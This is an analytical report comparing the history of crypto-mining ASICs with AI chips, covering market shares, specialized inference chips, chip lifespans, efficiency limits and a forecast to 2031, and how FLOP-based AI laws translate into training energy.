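The article also describes Galileo, a hypothetical 12 nm chip with simple programmable cores that send data to each other before it is needed. In simulations, one version ran trained models 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and was 7 times as energy-efficient, although the two chips had about the same peak speed. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 and 3.8 times as energy-efficient, but it was slower at training one language model, for which the H100 used 8-bit numbers.

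If these results are right, good design can still make up for being two or more nodes behind, as BitFury's did in 2013. But nobody has built Galileo, and simulations leave out the delays, bugs and unfinished software that affect real chips. Even in the simulations, the advantage shrank by almost half against a newer GPU. It was also far smaller than the 112-fold energy advantage that Taylor and his colleagues had forecast over the K20X.

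### GPUs and custom chips in late 2026

By the end of 2025, the five largest AI chip designers had shipped about 20 million chips, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips made up about half of that number and over 66% of the total computing capacity. Google was second with its TPUs, followed by Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs, while the others design chips specifically for neural networks. GPUs therefore still provided at least two-thirds of this capacity ten years after Google announced the TPU.

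These shares are uncertain, particularly for custom chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 the organization cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit speed with that of Nvidia's H100, so they don't reflect differences in memory or software.

Shipments of custom chips grew quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That was twice the capacity it shipped in the previous quarter and more than the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre.

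Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips at $16.7 billion, up 221% in a year. Total spending on AI chips was probably growing much more slowly, so custom chips were likely gaining market share. Spending at this scale makes Xie and colleagues' warning about new nodes less relevant to large AI companies. A chip that cost $500 million to design and was only 1.25 times as cost-effective as a GPU would pay for itself once it replaced $2.5 billion of planned GPU spending.

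Google now supplies TPUs to other companies. It agreed to provide at least a million to Anthropic, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7*. Broadcom is increasing production of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Most of these buyers train their own models and can write software for an unfamiliar chip. Smaller customers have more reason to stay with Nvidia, whose software Patel and Singh rate "very mature", compared with "moderate" for the start-ups Groq and Cerebras.

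TPUs are also becoming more specialized. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announces separate chips for training (8t) and for running trained models (8i), and says the 8i will deliver 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation, Ironwood. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, Google says both chips are twice as energy-efficient as Ironwood. If Google is comparing the new chips' 4-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed, the shorter format could account for the entire efficiency gain.

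CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive went further and said the 8i was at least comparable to Nvidia's Rubin. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Even the faster 8t has only about a third of Rubin's peak speed. But the performance of a chip for running models depends heavily on memory and communication, so peak speed alone can't show whether he is right.

### Chips for one type of model, or one model

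A few start-ups have specialized their chips much more than Google has. In June 2024, Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. It claimed that a server with eight Sohus could process 500,000 tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama. At two operations per weight for each token, each chip would have to do about 8.8 quadrillion operations per second. That is nearly twice the B200's 8-bit peak and slightly less than its 4-bit peak. If the claim held up, Sohu would be a very good chip, but its lead over GPUs would be much smaller than a mining ASIC's. As of early 2026, all performance figures for Sohu still came from Etched.

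Taalas, a Canadian start-up, took the approach closest to a mining ASIC. In February 2026 it presented the HC1, a chip with the weights of a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them from external memory. Taalas offered it through a demonstration chatbot and an online service, and reported about 17,000 tokens per second for one user.

A B200 can't match this speed for a single user. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200's memory bandwidth as 8 trillion bytes per second. With 4-bit weights, the chip would have to fetch 4 billion bytes for every token, which limits it to 2,000 tokens per second. The gap narrows when a GPU serves many users at once.

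The HC1 gets its speed by giving up the flexibility that kept TPUs useful. Taalas has to manufacture a new chip for each model, though it says only a couple of masks need to change and this takes about two months. Taalas also compressed the weights so heavily that the answers became somewhat worse. Monero's developers made ASICs useless by changing the mining algorithm every six months, and AI companies often replace their models at least as fast. A hard-wired chip makes sense for a model that people will keep using in large volumes after better ones come out. Llama 3.1 8B was already a year and a half old when Taalas presented its chip.

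### Growth in AI computing capacity

Most of the growth in AI computing comes from buying more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49) after inflation.

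Bitcoin's hash rate also grew mainly because miners bought more and better machines, but its pace was closer to 1.5-fold a year between 2020 and 2024. A miner who adds machines takes coins from other miners, while an AI company that adds chips can serve more users or train larger models.

Peak arithmetic speed probably understates the recent growth. Epoch AI also estimates the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model many times. That capacity, measured to include memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips have been improving faster at agent work than at peak arithmetic, even though they have less memory bandwidth for each operation.

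Total electricity use has risen despite efficiency gains. If the computing capacity sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 30% to 40% a year, each year's new chips draw about 1.8 to 1.9 times as much power as the previous year's.

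## Where the comparison holds, where it fails, and the forecast it supports

Investors and mining companies often use Bitcoin's history to predict that custom chips (ASICs) will replace GPUs in AI. Trefis' stock analysis *Bitcoin Escaped GPU Cost, Is AI Next?* gives a careful version of the argument. GPUs were the best mining hardware until ASICs displaced them. Training AI models may still need flexible GPUs, but most future demand will come from running trained models (inference), which is repetitive, predictable and sensitive to cost. Custom chips do this kind of work best, so Nvidia could lose its main source of growth.

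In *What Is an AI ASIC?*, Philpot, the marketing director of the mining-services company Luxor, credits AI ASICs with three to eight times the power efficiency of GPUs and a 50% to 67% lower cost per token. He puts design costs at $10 million to more than $100 million. By the two-for-two rule, a $100 million design that halves costs pays for itself once it replaces $200 million of GPU spending, a small sum for a large AI company. *The Rise of LLM ASICs* claims 10 to 50 times better performance per watt, but its benchmarks cover only speed. They show a chip from the start-up Groq generating text about three times as fast as Nvidia's H100s.

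The argument is right that AI companies have good reason to buy custom chips, and they are buying many more of them. It is much weaker on what happens to GPU makers. Nine months after the first customer received a mining ASIC, a Radeon 7970 GPU no longer earned enough from mining to pay for electricity at 20 cents per kWh. But GPUs still provide most AI computing capacity ten years after Google announced the TPU.

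Even the forecasts that Philpot cites don't predict a repeat of mining. Bloomberg Intelligence expects custom chips to take 19% of spending on AI accelerators in 2033, up from 8% in 2024. If that share is about right, four-fifths of the money would still go to other chips, mainly GPUs. The dollar figures already look too low, though. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the whole market to reach $604 billion in 2033, but Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89 billion in a single quarter of 2026 (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

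Nvidia can also sell specialized chips itself, whereas in mining the GPU makers left ASICs to start-ups. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its staff, and three months later it presented a chip based on that technology.

### Models change while engineers design the chip

A Bitcoin chip designer knows exactly what the chip will compute for its whole life. Philpot estimates that an AI ASIC takes two to four years to develop, and it must then stay useful for several more. Epoch AI measured how long companies keep using a chip design to train frontier models, defined as the ten largest at the time of publication. For five designs released since 2017, the median time from the chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

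An engineer who starts work on a training chip today has to guess what models will look like six to eight years from now. Eight years ago, transformers made up only about a fifth of Google's neural-network work.

This matters much less for a programmable chip such as the TPU than for a hard-wired one, and the TPU's basic design has lasted through these changes. Designers also get some warning of changes in number formats, since Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to come into wide use.

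### Software

The whole mining loop fits in a few lines of code, so the maker of a new mining chip doesn't need to attract programmers. Philpot's *From ASICs to GPUs* compares the work of running an ASIC with that of running a GPU server. A miner plugs in an ASIC, connects it to a pool and starts earning. A GPU server needs an operating system, drivers and firmware that work together, and its owner also has to find customers.

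Nvidia has spent more than 15 years building CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run their code on its chips. A rival with better circuits can still lose because customers would have to rewrite and retune their programs. Google, Amazon and OpenAI can afford that work, which is one reason custom chips have spread among the largest buyers first.

Software can also end a chip's useful life. Nvidia ended CUDA support for the V100's generation in August 2025, eight years after the chip came out (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). Software could make a Bitcoin mining ASIC obsolete only if Bitcoin changed its hash function.

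### Memory and links between chips

Research on superconducting chips shows how differently mining and AI depend on memory. These chips work at about −269 °C, where some metals carry current without resistance, and their circuits need very little energy to switch. But nobody has developed dense memory for them, so in *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019), Tannu, Das and colleagues looked for a task that needs almost no memory and chose Bitcoin mining.

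They calculated that copying an existing mining chip into superconducting circuits would make it 10.6 times as energy-efficient, and that redesigning it would make it up to 46 times as efficient. Including the energy for cooling, the gain over an Antminer S9 was 15-fold, which would bring energy use to about 6.5 J/TH, still well ahead of the best machines of 2026. Per operation, additions and multiplications used about a tenth as much energy as in an ordinary chip, but reading a number from the chip's registers used just as much, so a technology like this could greatly improve mining but do very little for AI.

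An AI chip needs enough memory as well as fast memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that when a model works as an agent, the arithmetic units and the memory connection can both be partly idle because the chip has run out of memory. Each agent's record of earlier steps takes up memory, so fewer agents can run at once. In SemiAnalysis' benchmark of agent work, long conversations fill the chip's fast memory, so the software moves some of the data to slower memory or to disks. The next limit is the speed of the links between chips, which mining machines hardly need.

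Custom chips have no advantage over Nvidia's in memory, because their makers buy the same high-bandwidth memory. This is the fast, stacked kind that sits next to an AI processor, and three companies make most of the world's supply. Epoch AI reports that it is the most expensive component of an AI chip, that AI chips used more than 90% of production in 2025, and that prices jumped in early 2026.

### Mining rewards are fixed, but AI revenue isn't

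Miners compete for the same number of new coins however many machines they run. The network's average hash rate rose by about 34% in 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026). At a constant bitcoin price, that increase alone would cut each machine's revenue by a quarter. Hashrate Index's *2025 Bitcoin Mining Year in Review* reports that revenue per unit of hash rate fell to record lows that year, even though bitcoin reached a record price of $124,485.

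AI computing has no such rule, and rental prices show the difference. One-year contracts for an H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026, according to Zeoli. Over the same period, chip companies were adding computing capacity faster than ever. Demand grew faster than supply, but it may not always do so. H100s rented for more than $8 an hour in 2023, and a glut could push prices down again.

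Electricity also matters less to the owner of an AI chip than to a crypto miner. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an H100 running at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kWh, a tenth of its $30,000 price. By the same calculation, an Antminer S9 would use $5,800 of electricity, almost three times its price. Mining companies therefore put efficiency above nearly everything else, while AI companies may prefer a chip with more memory or a lower price. This could slow progress in FLOP per joule, except where a site has run out of power.

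### Factories, one-time gains and scarce power

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and many mining chips, so a delay to its next process node would slow both. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. AI has more chip designers than mining, but both industries rely on these suppliers.

AI chips have also had a large one-time gain from specialization, and GPUs already have much of it. Google's first TPU servers were 14 to 16 times as energy-efficient as GPU servers. By 2024, Meta's custom chip, MTIA, had only a 1.5-times advantage over the H100 GPU, with 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule against 1.4 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Custom chips may reach Philpot's three to eight times on some workloads, but peak efficiency doesn't support it as a general figure.

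Power is scarce in both industries. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The miner Cipher Mining renamed itself Cipher Digital and has leased out 600 MW, half of it to Amazon's cloud business. Philpot says large data centres have no free capacity until 2028 or 2029, but he warns miners not to expect to move as quickly as they are used to. Miners can start up a new ASIC within days, but buying GPU servers takes 6 to 18 months, and many mining sites would need new cooling and much faster networks.

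### Which coin is the best guide to which workload

For most AI work, the memory-hard currencies are a better guide than Bitcoin. The table matches AI workloads with the mining case that has the most similar limits, and the last column gives the energy advantage of custom chips there.

| AI workload | Closest mining case | Advantage in mining |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text for a few users | Ethash (Ethereum) | about 2.5× |
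| Varied models on a programmable AI chip | RandomX (Monero) | about 1.4× to 4× |
| One small model wired into a chip | CryptoNight (Monero) | about 53×, until the calculation changed |
| Training and reading prompts | Bitcoin, if GPUs had a built-in hashing circuit | no real example |

Generating text resembles mining Ethash because in both, memory speed largely determines how fast the chip runs. The resemblance weakens when a chip serves many users at once. Bitmain's RandomX machine, like the TPU, seems to be a simplified but still programmable processor.

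Training resembles Bitcoin mining in needing a huge amount of regular arithmetic, but every recent AI GPU already has a special circuit for matrix multiplication. Ordinary GPUs in 2013 had no such circuit for SHA-256. In Ren and Devadas' calculation, adding a built-in circuit of this kind reduced the ASIC's advantage from about 100 times to 7 times. Training also depends on links between thousands of chips, and the mining cases provide no evidence about that.

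### How long the machines stay useful

Fortune (2021) reported an estimate that mining machines lasted only 1.29 years on average. This now looks far too short, since the machines in use are three to four years behind the best ones on sale. Some machines are also used again after their owners retire them. The Bitcoin Adoption Forecast, from a website that promotes Bitcoin, cites the Cambridge finding that owners sell, repurpose or recycle 86.9% of retired equipment.

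The dispute over how long AI chips last began as an argument about accounting. Companies depreciate a chip by spreading its cost over its expected life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University put the realistic life of an AI chip at two to three years, while Nvidia defends four to six, according to AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025).

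Amazon and Meta disagree about how long servers will last. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in January 2025 because of the pace of AI development, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Hudson Labs also reports that Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit.

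Physical wear doesn't seem to be the main problem. Critics often cite a 9% annual failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3, but Zeoli points out that this figure counts interruptions, many of which need only a restart. At an American supercomputing centre, owners replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These rates come from only six failed cards, so they could easily be off by a factor of two or more, but they are still hard to reconcile with 9%.

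Kshirsagar makes a more serious economic argument in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). He doubts that there are enough buyers for old chips, and in December 2025 he wrote that rents had fallen almost to operating costs. But Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, including data centre space, and uses the same figure for an H100. When Kshirsagar wrote, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, about five times that estimate, and an A100 for $1.35, more than three times. The H100's rent had risen to $2.75 an hour by September 2026.

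An H100 draws about 1.4 kW if we double its rated power to include the server, networking and cooling, so at $2.75 an hour it earns nearly $2 per kWh. An Antminer S21 XP, a Bitcoin mining machine, earned 5.9 cents per kWh in early December 2026. A rise in electricity prices that would shut down a mine would hardly affect the H100.

Kshirsagar also argues that an old chip can be worth replacing while it is still profitable, if the site has no spare power. Suppose a new $40,000 chip draws as much power as the H100 and does three times as much work. At the same price for the work, it would earn $8.25 an hour. Its purchase price, spread over five years of constant use, comes to only $0.91 an hour, so the owner would make more money by replacing the H100.

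The argument assumes that owners can get the new chip. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief said supply would stay tight until at least the end of fiscal 2028, so for now many owners have reason to keep their old chips alongside new ones. Duprey notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older chips.

AI chips have so far stayed in use longer than most mining machines. Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years, and Google's stopped offering the 2016 P100 in September 2026. But AI chips earn much of their money early, as mining machines did. By Zeoli's estimate, an H100 bought in 2023 will bring in about $101,000 over six years after running costs, 32% of it in the first year. At the rate mining difficulty grew from 2020 to 2024, a mining machine mined 35% of its lifetime coins in its first year. A chip can run profitably for eight years and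 still lose most of its earning power in the first three, so both sides of the accounting dispute can be partly right.

### The physical limit

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary digital chips, known as CMOS, could ever become. They started from Landauer's principle, a law of physics by which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times as much. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, so their formula has two parts:

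energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

In the middle of the estimated ranges, a 4-bit operation takes 300 switches at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, plus 300 wires, each 49 nanometres long and running at about 0.24 volts. Together, the switches use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

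Ho and colleagues then drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges. The typical result (the geometric mean) was lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because a high value for either part is enough to make the operation use a lot of energy. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit at 16 bits is a sixteenth of this, or 207 times the efficiency of an H100. At 8 bits it is about 1,200 trillion operations per joule, roughly 120 times Rubin's 9.7 trillion.

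One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, and two are a factor of 25. At the low end of the wider range, the 8-bit limit would be 47 trillion, less than five times Rubin's efficiency. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a similar range, but its numbers come from Ho and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic limit of about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 10 trillion operations per joule. It cites Ho and colleagues, but their limit for 4-bit operations allows about 470 times as many per joule. Rubin already does 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, so 10 trillion can't be a general limit for CMOS.

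The estimate by Ho and colleagues also assumes a conventional design, so it excludes chips that recycle charge, like those Bitdeer hoped to build, and analog chips, which compute with continuous signals. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ joules per operation for new kinds of devices, which would use 100 to 10,000 times less energy than today's whole systems. This is a research goal, and such devices are unlikely to be used in large numbers of AI chips by 2031.

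Memory could limit a chip's energy efficiency long before arithmetic reaches its own limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching an 8-bit weight takes about 40. The chip does two operations with that weight for each user. With 100 users at once, the 40 picojoules are spread over 200 operations, or 0.2 picojoules each. That would hold the chip to about 5 trillion operations per joule even if its arithmetic used no energy.

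### A forecast to 2031

The forecast starts from Rubin's 8-bit efficiency in September 2026 and covers five years:

efficiency in 2031 = 9.7 trillion × 2^(60 ÷ doubling time in months) × any one-time jump

| Case | Doubling time | One-time jump | Gain by 2031 | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining's rate since 2016 | 35 months | none | 3.3× | 32 |
| Recent AI rate at 8 bits | 29 months | none | 4.2× | 41 |
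| Mining's rate with a jump | 35 months | 2.5× | 8.2× | 80 |
| Recent AI rate with a jump | 29 months | 2.5× | 10.5× | 102 |

The first two results are close together, and the choice of period matters more than the choice of industry. Air-cooled mining machines have improved more slowly since 2022, with a doubling time of 46 months, the same as for AI chips at 16 bits since 2017. That rate would give a gain of only 2.5 times. Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year would give 5.4 times, and its other figure, a doubling time of 2.7 years, would give 3.6 times. The 2.7-year figure may come from older 32-bit data, since Ho and colleagues cite the same figure for GPUs in that format.

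The jump of 2.5 times comes from the best Ethash machine. For a rough upper bound, Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 has around 49,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare multiplier might need 4,800. If all the extra transistors wasted energy in proportion to their number, a perfect fixed-function chip could be about 10 times as efficient. But many are idle at any moment or do useful work such as storing data. By Dally's figures, removing instruction overhead would save 18% of the energy, a gain in efficiency of only 1.2 times.

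A jump in efficiency would also apply only to the work that moves to the new chips. If they took over a fifth of all AI computing and were 2.5 times as efficient, total electricity use would fall by 12%, which equals an average efficiency gain of 1.14 times. The industry-wide gain would then be 3.7 times at mining's rate and 4.8 times at the recent AI rate.

The evidence therefore best supports a gain of roughly 2.5 to 5.5 times by 2031 for leading programmable chips. Even the highest case in the table, 102 trillion operations per joule, is less than a tenth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit. At the recent rate of improvement for AI chips, they would reach that estimate around 2043. If the low end of Ho and colleagues' range is correct, chips would be close to the limit by 2032, and progress would probably slow before then.

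These figures describe peak arithmetic. A chip that performs 41 trillion operations per joule would have to use each 8-bit weight for about 800 users or tokens at a time, compared with about 200 at Rubin's efficiency, to avoid using more energy on memory than on arithmetic. Unless memory also becomes more efficient, many services will gain less than the table suggests.

### What would favour each case

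The first two cases will be hard to tell apart for several years. By September 2028, efficiency would reach 15.6 trillion operations per joule at mining's rate and 17.2 trillion at the AI rate. That 10% difference is smaller than the difference between Rubin's two reported power settings, which change its efficiency by about a fifth.

The reasons for an improvement will be more informative than its size. If gains at a fixed number format match the energy savings that TSMC advertises for its new nodes, AI chips are following the mining pattern. Larger gains would suggest that designers are still finding better circuits or ways to move less data. A new number format could also help, but at the usual pace of adoption it would have to appear in chips by about 2028 to be in wide use by 2031.

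The best evidence for a jump would be an independent test in which a fixed-function chip ran a large, current model on less than half the electricity of a GPU from the same year. The test would have to count the electricity used by memory and the rest of the server, with the GPU serving as many users at once as it efficiently could. It would also help if AI companies started keeping the same model in heavy use for two or three years instead of replacing it every few months.

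None of these signs would show that mining was a good guide, because AI chips could match its pace by coincidence. Suppose that AI and the earlier technologies were random draws from one reference class. With n earlier cases, the chance that AI's result would fall outside their range is 2 ÷ (n + 1). That is two-thirds with only Bitcoin and Ethereum, and it would still be 40% after adding the video decoders and graphics chips that Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied, for a total of four cases. With 30 cases, it would be about 6%. Bitcoin and Ethereum also aren't independent, since Bitmain made machines for both and the same chip factories served both.

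## 2023 to 2026: legal thresholds in FLOP, and what energy thresholds would do

Lawmakers who want to regulate powerful AI models have mostly set thresholds based on the number of operations used in training. These thresholds stay fixed while chips and training methods improve. If leading chips become 2.5 to 5.5 times as efficient by 2031, the same number of operations will need far less electricity, so thresholds based on operations and on energy would come to cover quite different models.

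### The thresholds in late 2026

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | revoked in January 2025 | reports to the government on training and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | in force, with fines possible since August | notification, testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | in force since January | public safety information, plus a safety framework from large companies |
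| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | published safety protocols from large companies |

President Biden's executive order had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required companies to report any computer cluster that could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but state law still used the 10²⁶ threshold.

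Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the estimated number of operations and how the provider estimated it. The provider must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, have it withdrawn from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover.

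Providers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become its provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. The article also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but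 that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations toward its threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, and the Legislature decides whether to make them. The process is therefore less automatic than Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) makes it sound when it describes the definitions as "to be updated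 annually".

New York changed its test in 2026. The original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from them (smaller models trained on a larger one's output) at a cost of more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the $100 million test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers now qualify as large based on revenue, as in California. The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

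### Counting the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, compare two ways to count. A developer can start from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × utilization

Another way to estimate training compute is to count six operations per weight per token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed count that includes the extra work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple rule is about 6% too low. By either count, the model is above the EU's threshold and below California's. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two.

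Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each training move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting the self-play therefore makes its total about 540 times as high. Erben and colleagues would count it, because the games were of little use for training any other network. They would leave out synthetic data, such as text written by another model, because other developers can reuse it. But a recital in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities, so it may well count under EU law.

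Developers can also combine finished models. If a company builds one large model from ten smaller ones that each took 10²⁵ operations, the total could be counted as 10²⁶ or 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommend using the figure for the largest component, mainly because it is practical, but they admit that companies could exploit this to hide training.

### A FLOP is a less uniform unit than a hash

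Every Bitcoin hash is the same calculation, but a FLOP may be a 32-bit multiplication or a much simpler 4-bit one, and none of the laws specifies the number of bits. This would have mattered for the cluster rule in Biden's order, which had a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching it takes about 51,000 of Nvidia's H100s at 8 bits, but about 101,000 at 16 bits.

There is a case for ignoring the number of bits in a training law. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained at 16. American export rules for chips instead multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This is sensible for comparing hardware, but in a training law it would halve the count for a developer who switched from 16 to 8 bits and ended up with nearly the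 same model.

Very short formats are more troublesome. BitNet, an experimental network with one-bit weights, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual six operations per weight per token could fall to 0.16 for BitNet. They divide six by 38.3, the ratio of the energy used by ordinary arithmetic (7.66 picojoules) to that used by BitNet's (0.20 picojoules). This is an energy saving, and a chip would still have to do all the additions. If regulators accepted the method, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would count as 2.6 × 10²⁴ and drop below even the EU's threshold.

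### Converting operations into electricity

To work out how much electricity a training run needs, we can use:

energy = operations ÷ (peak FLOP per joule × utilization) × overhead for servers and cooling

An H100 can perform at most 1.41 trillion 16-bit FLOP per joule. At 40% utilization it delivers 0.565 trillion, so 10²⁶ operations take 1.77 × 10¹⁴ joules. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 3.6 × 10¹² joules, so the chips would use 49 GWh. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so the site would use about 98 GWh.

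The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's Rubin, released in 2026, and for an imaginary chip four times as efficient, which is within the forecast range for 2031. It assumes 40% utilization and an overhead factor of two throughout.

| Chip | Format | Peak, trillion operations per joule | 10²⁶ operations, chips only | 10²⁶ operations, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.41 | 49 GWh | 98 GWh |
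| H100 | 8-bit | 2.8 | 25 GWh | 49 GWh |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 2.2 | 32 GWh | 63 GWh |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 9.7 | 7.2 GWh | 14 GWh |
| Four times Rubin | 16-bit | 8.8 | 7.9 GWh | 16 GWh |
| Four times Rubin | 8-bit | 39 | 1.8 GWh | 3.6 GWh |

Reaching the EU's threshold takes a tenth as much energy in every row. The number format matters more than the choice between the two existing chips. Moving from an H100 to a Rubin at 16 bits saves about a third of the electricity, while switching from 16 to 8 bits on a Rubin saves more than three-quarters.

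These estimates also depend on the assumed utilization and overhead. Erben and colleagues report utilization between 20% and 60% for language models, which puts the chips' energy use in the first row between 33 and 98 GWh. The assumed overhead may be too high for Rubin. Nvidia's plan for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre implies an overhead factor of about 1.4, which would reduce a site's energy use at 8 bits from 14 GWh to 10 GWh.

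The Bitcoin network, at an estimated 190 terawatt-hours a year, uses 98 GWh, the largest figure in the table, in about four and a half hours. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of training. At $50 per megawatt-hour, it would cost about $5 million for this run, while renting the H100s at September 2026 prices would cost about $193 million.

### How each threshold drifts

A fixed threshold in operations gets cheaper to reach as computing gets cheaper. In 2023, when H100s rented for more than $8 an hour, a training run that reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have cost at least $56 million at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, it would have cost $12 million, but by September 2026 rents had risen to $2.75 and the same run cost $19 million. Over longer periods, better chips should still reduce the cost, so smaller developers will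 cross a threshold meant for the largest ones.

Nobody can predict with much precision how many models this will add. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges stretched from 25 to 2,007 models. Such a wide forecast is of little help to a regulator deciding how many people to hire.

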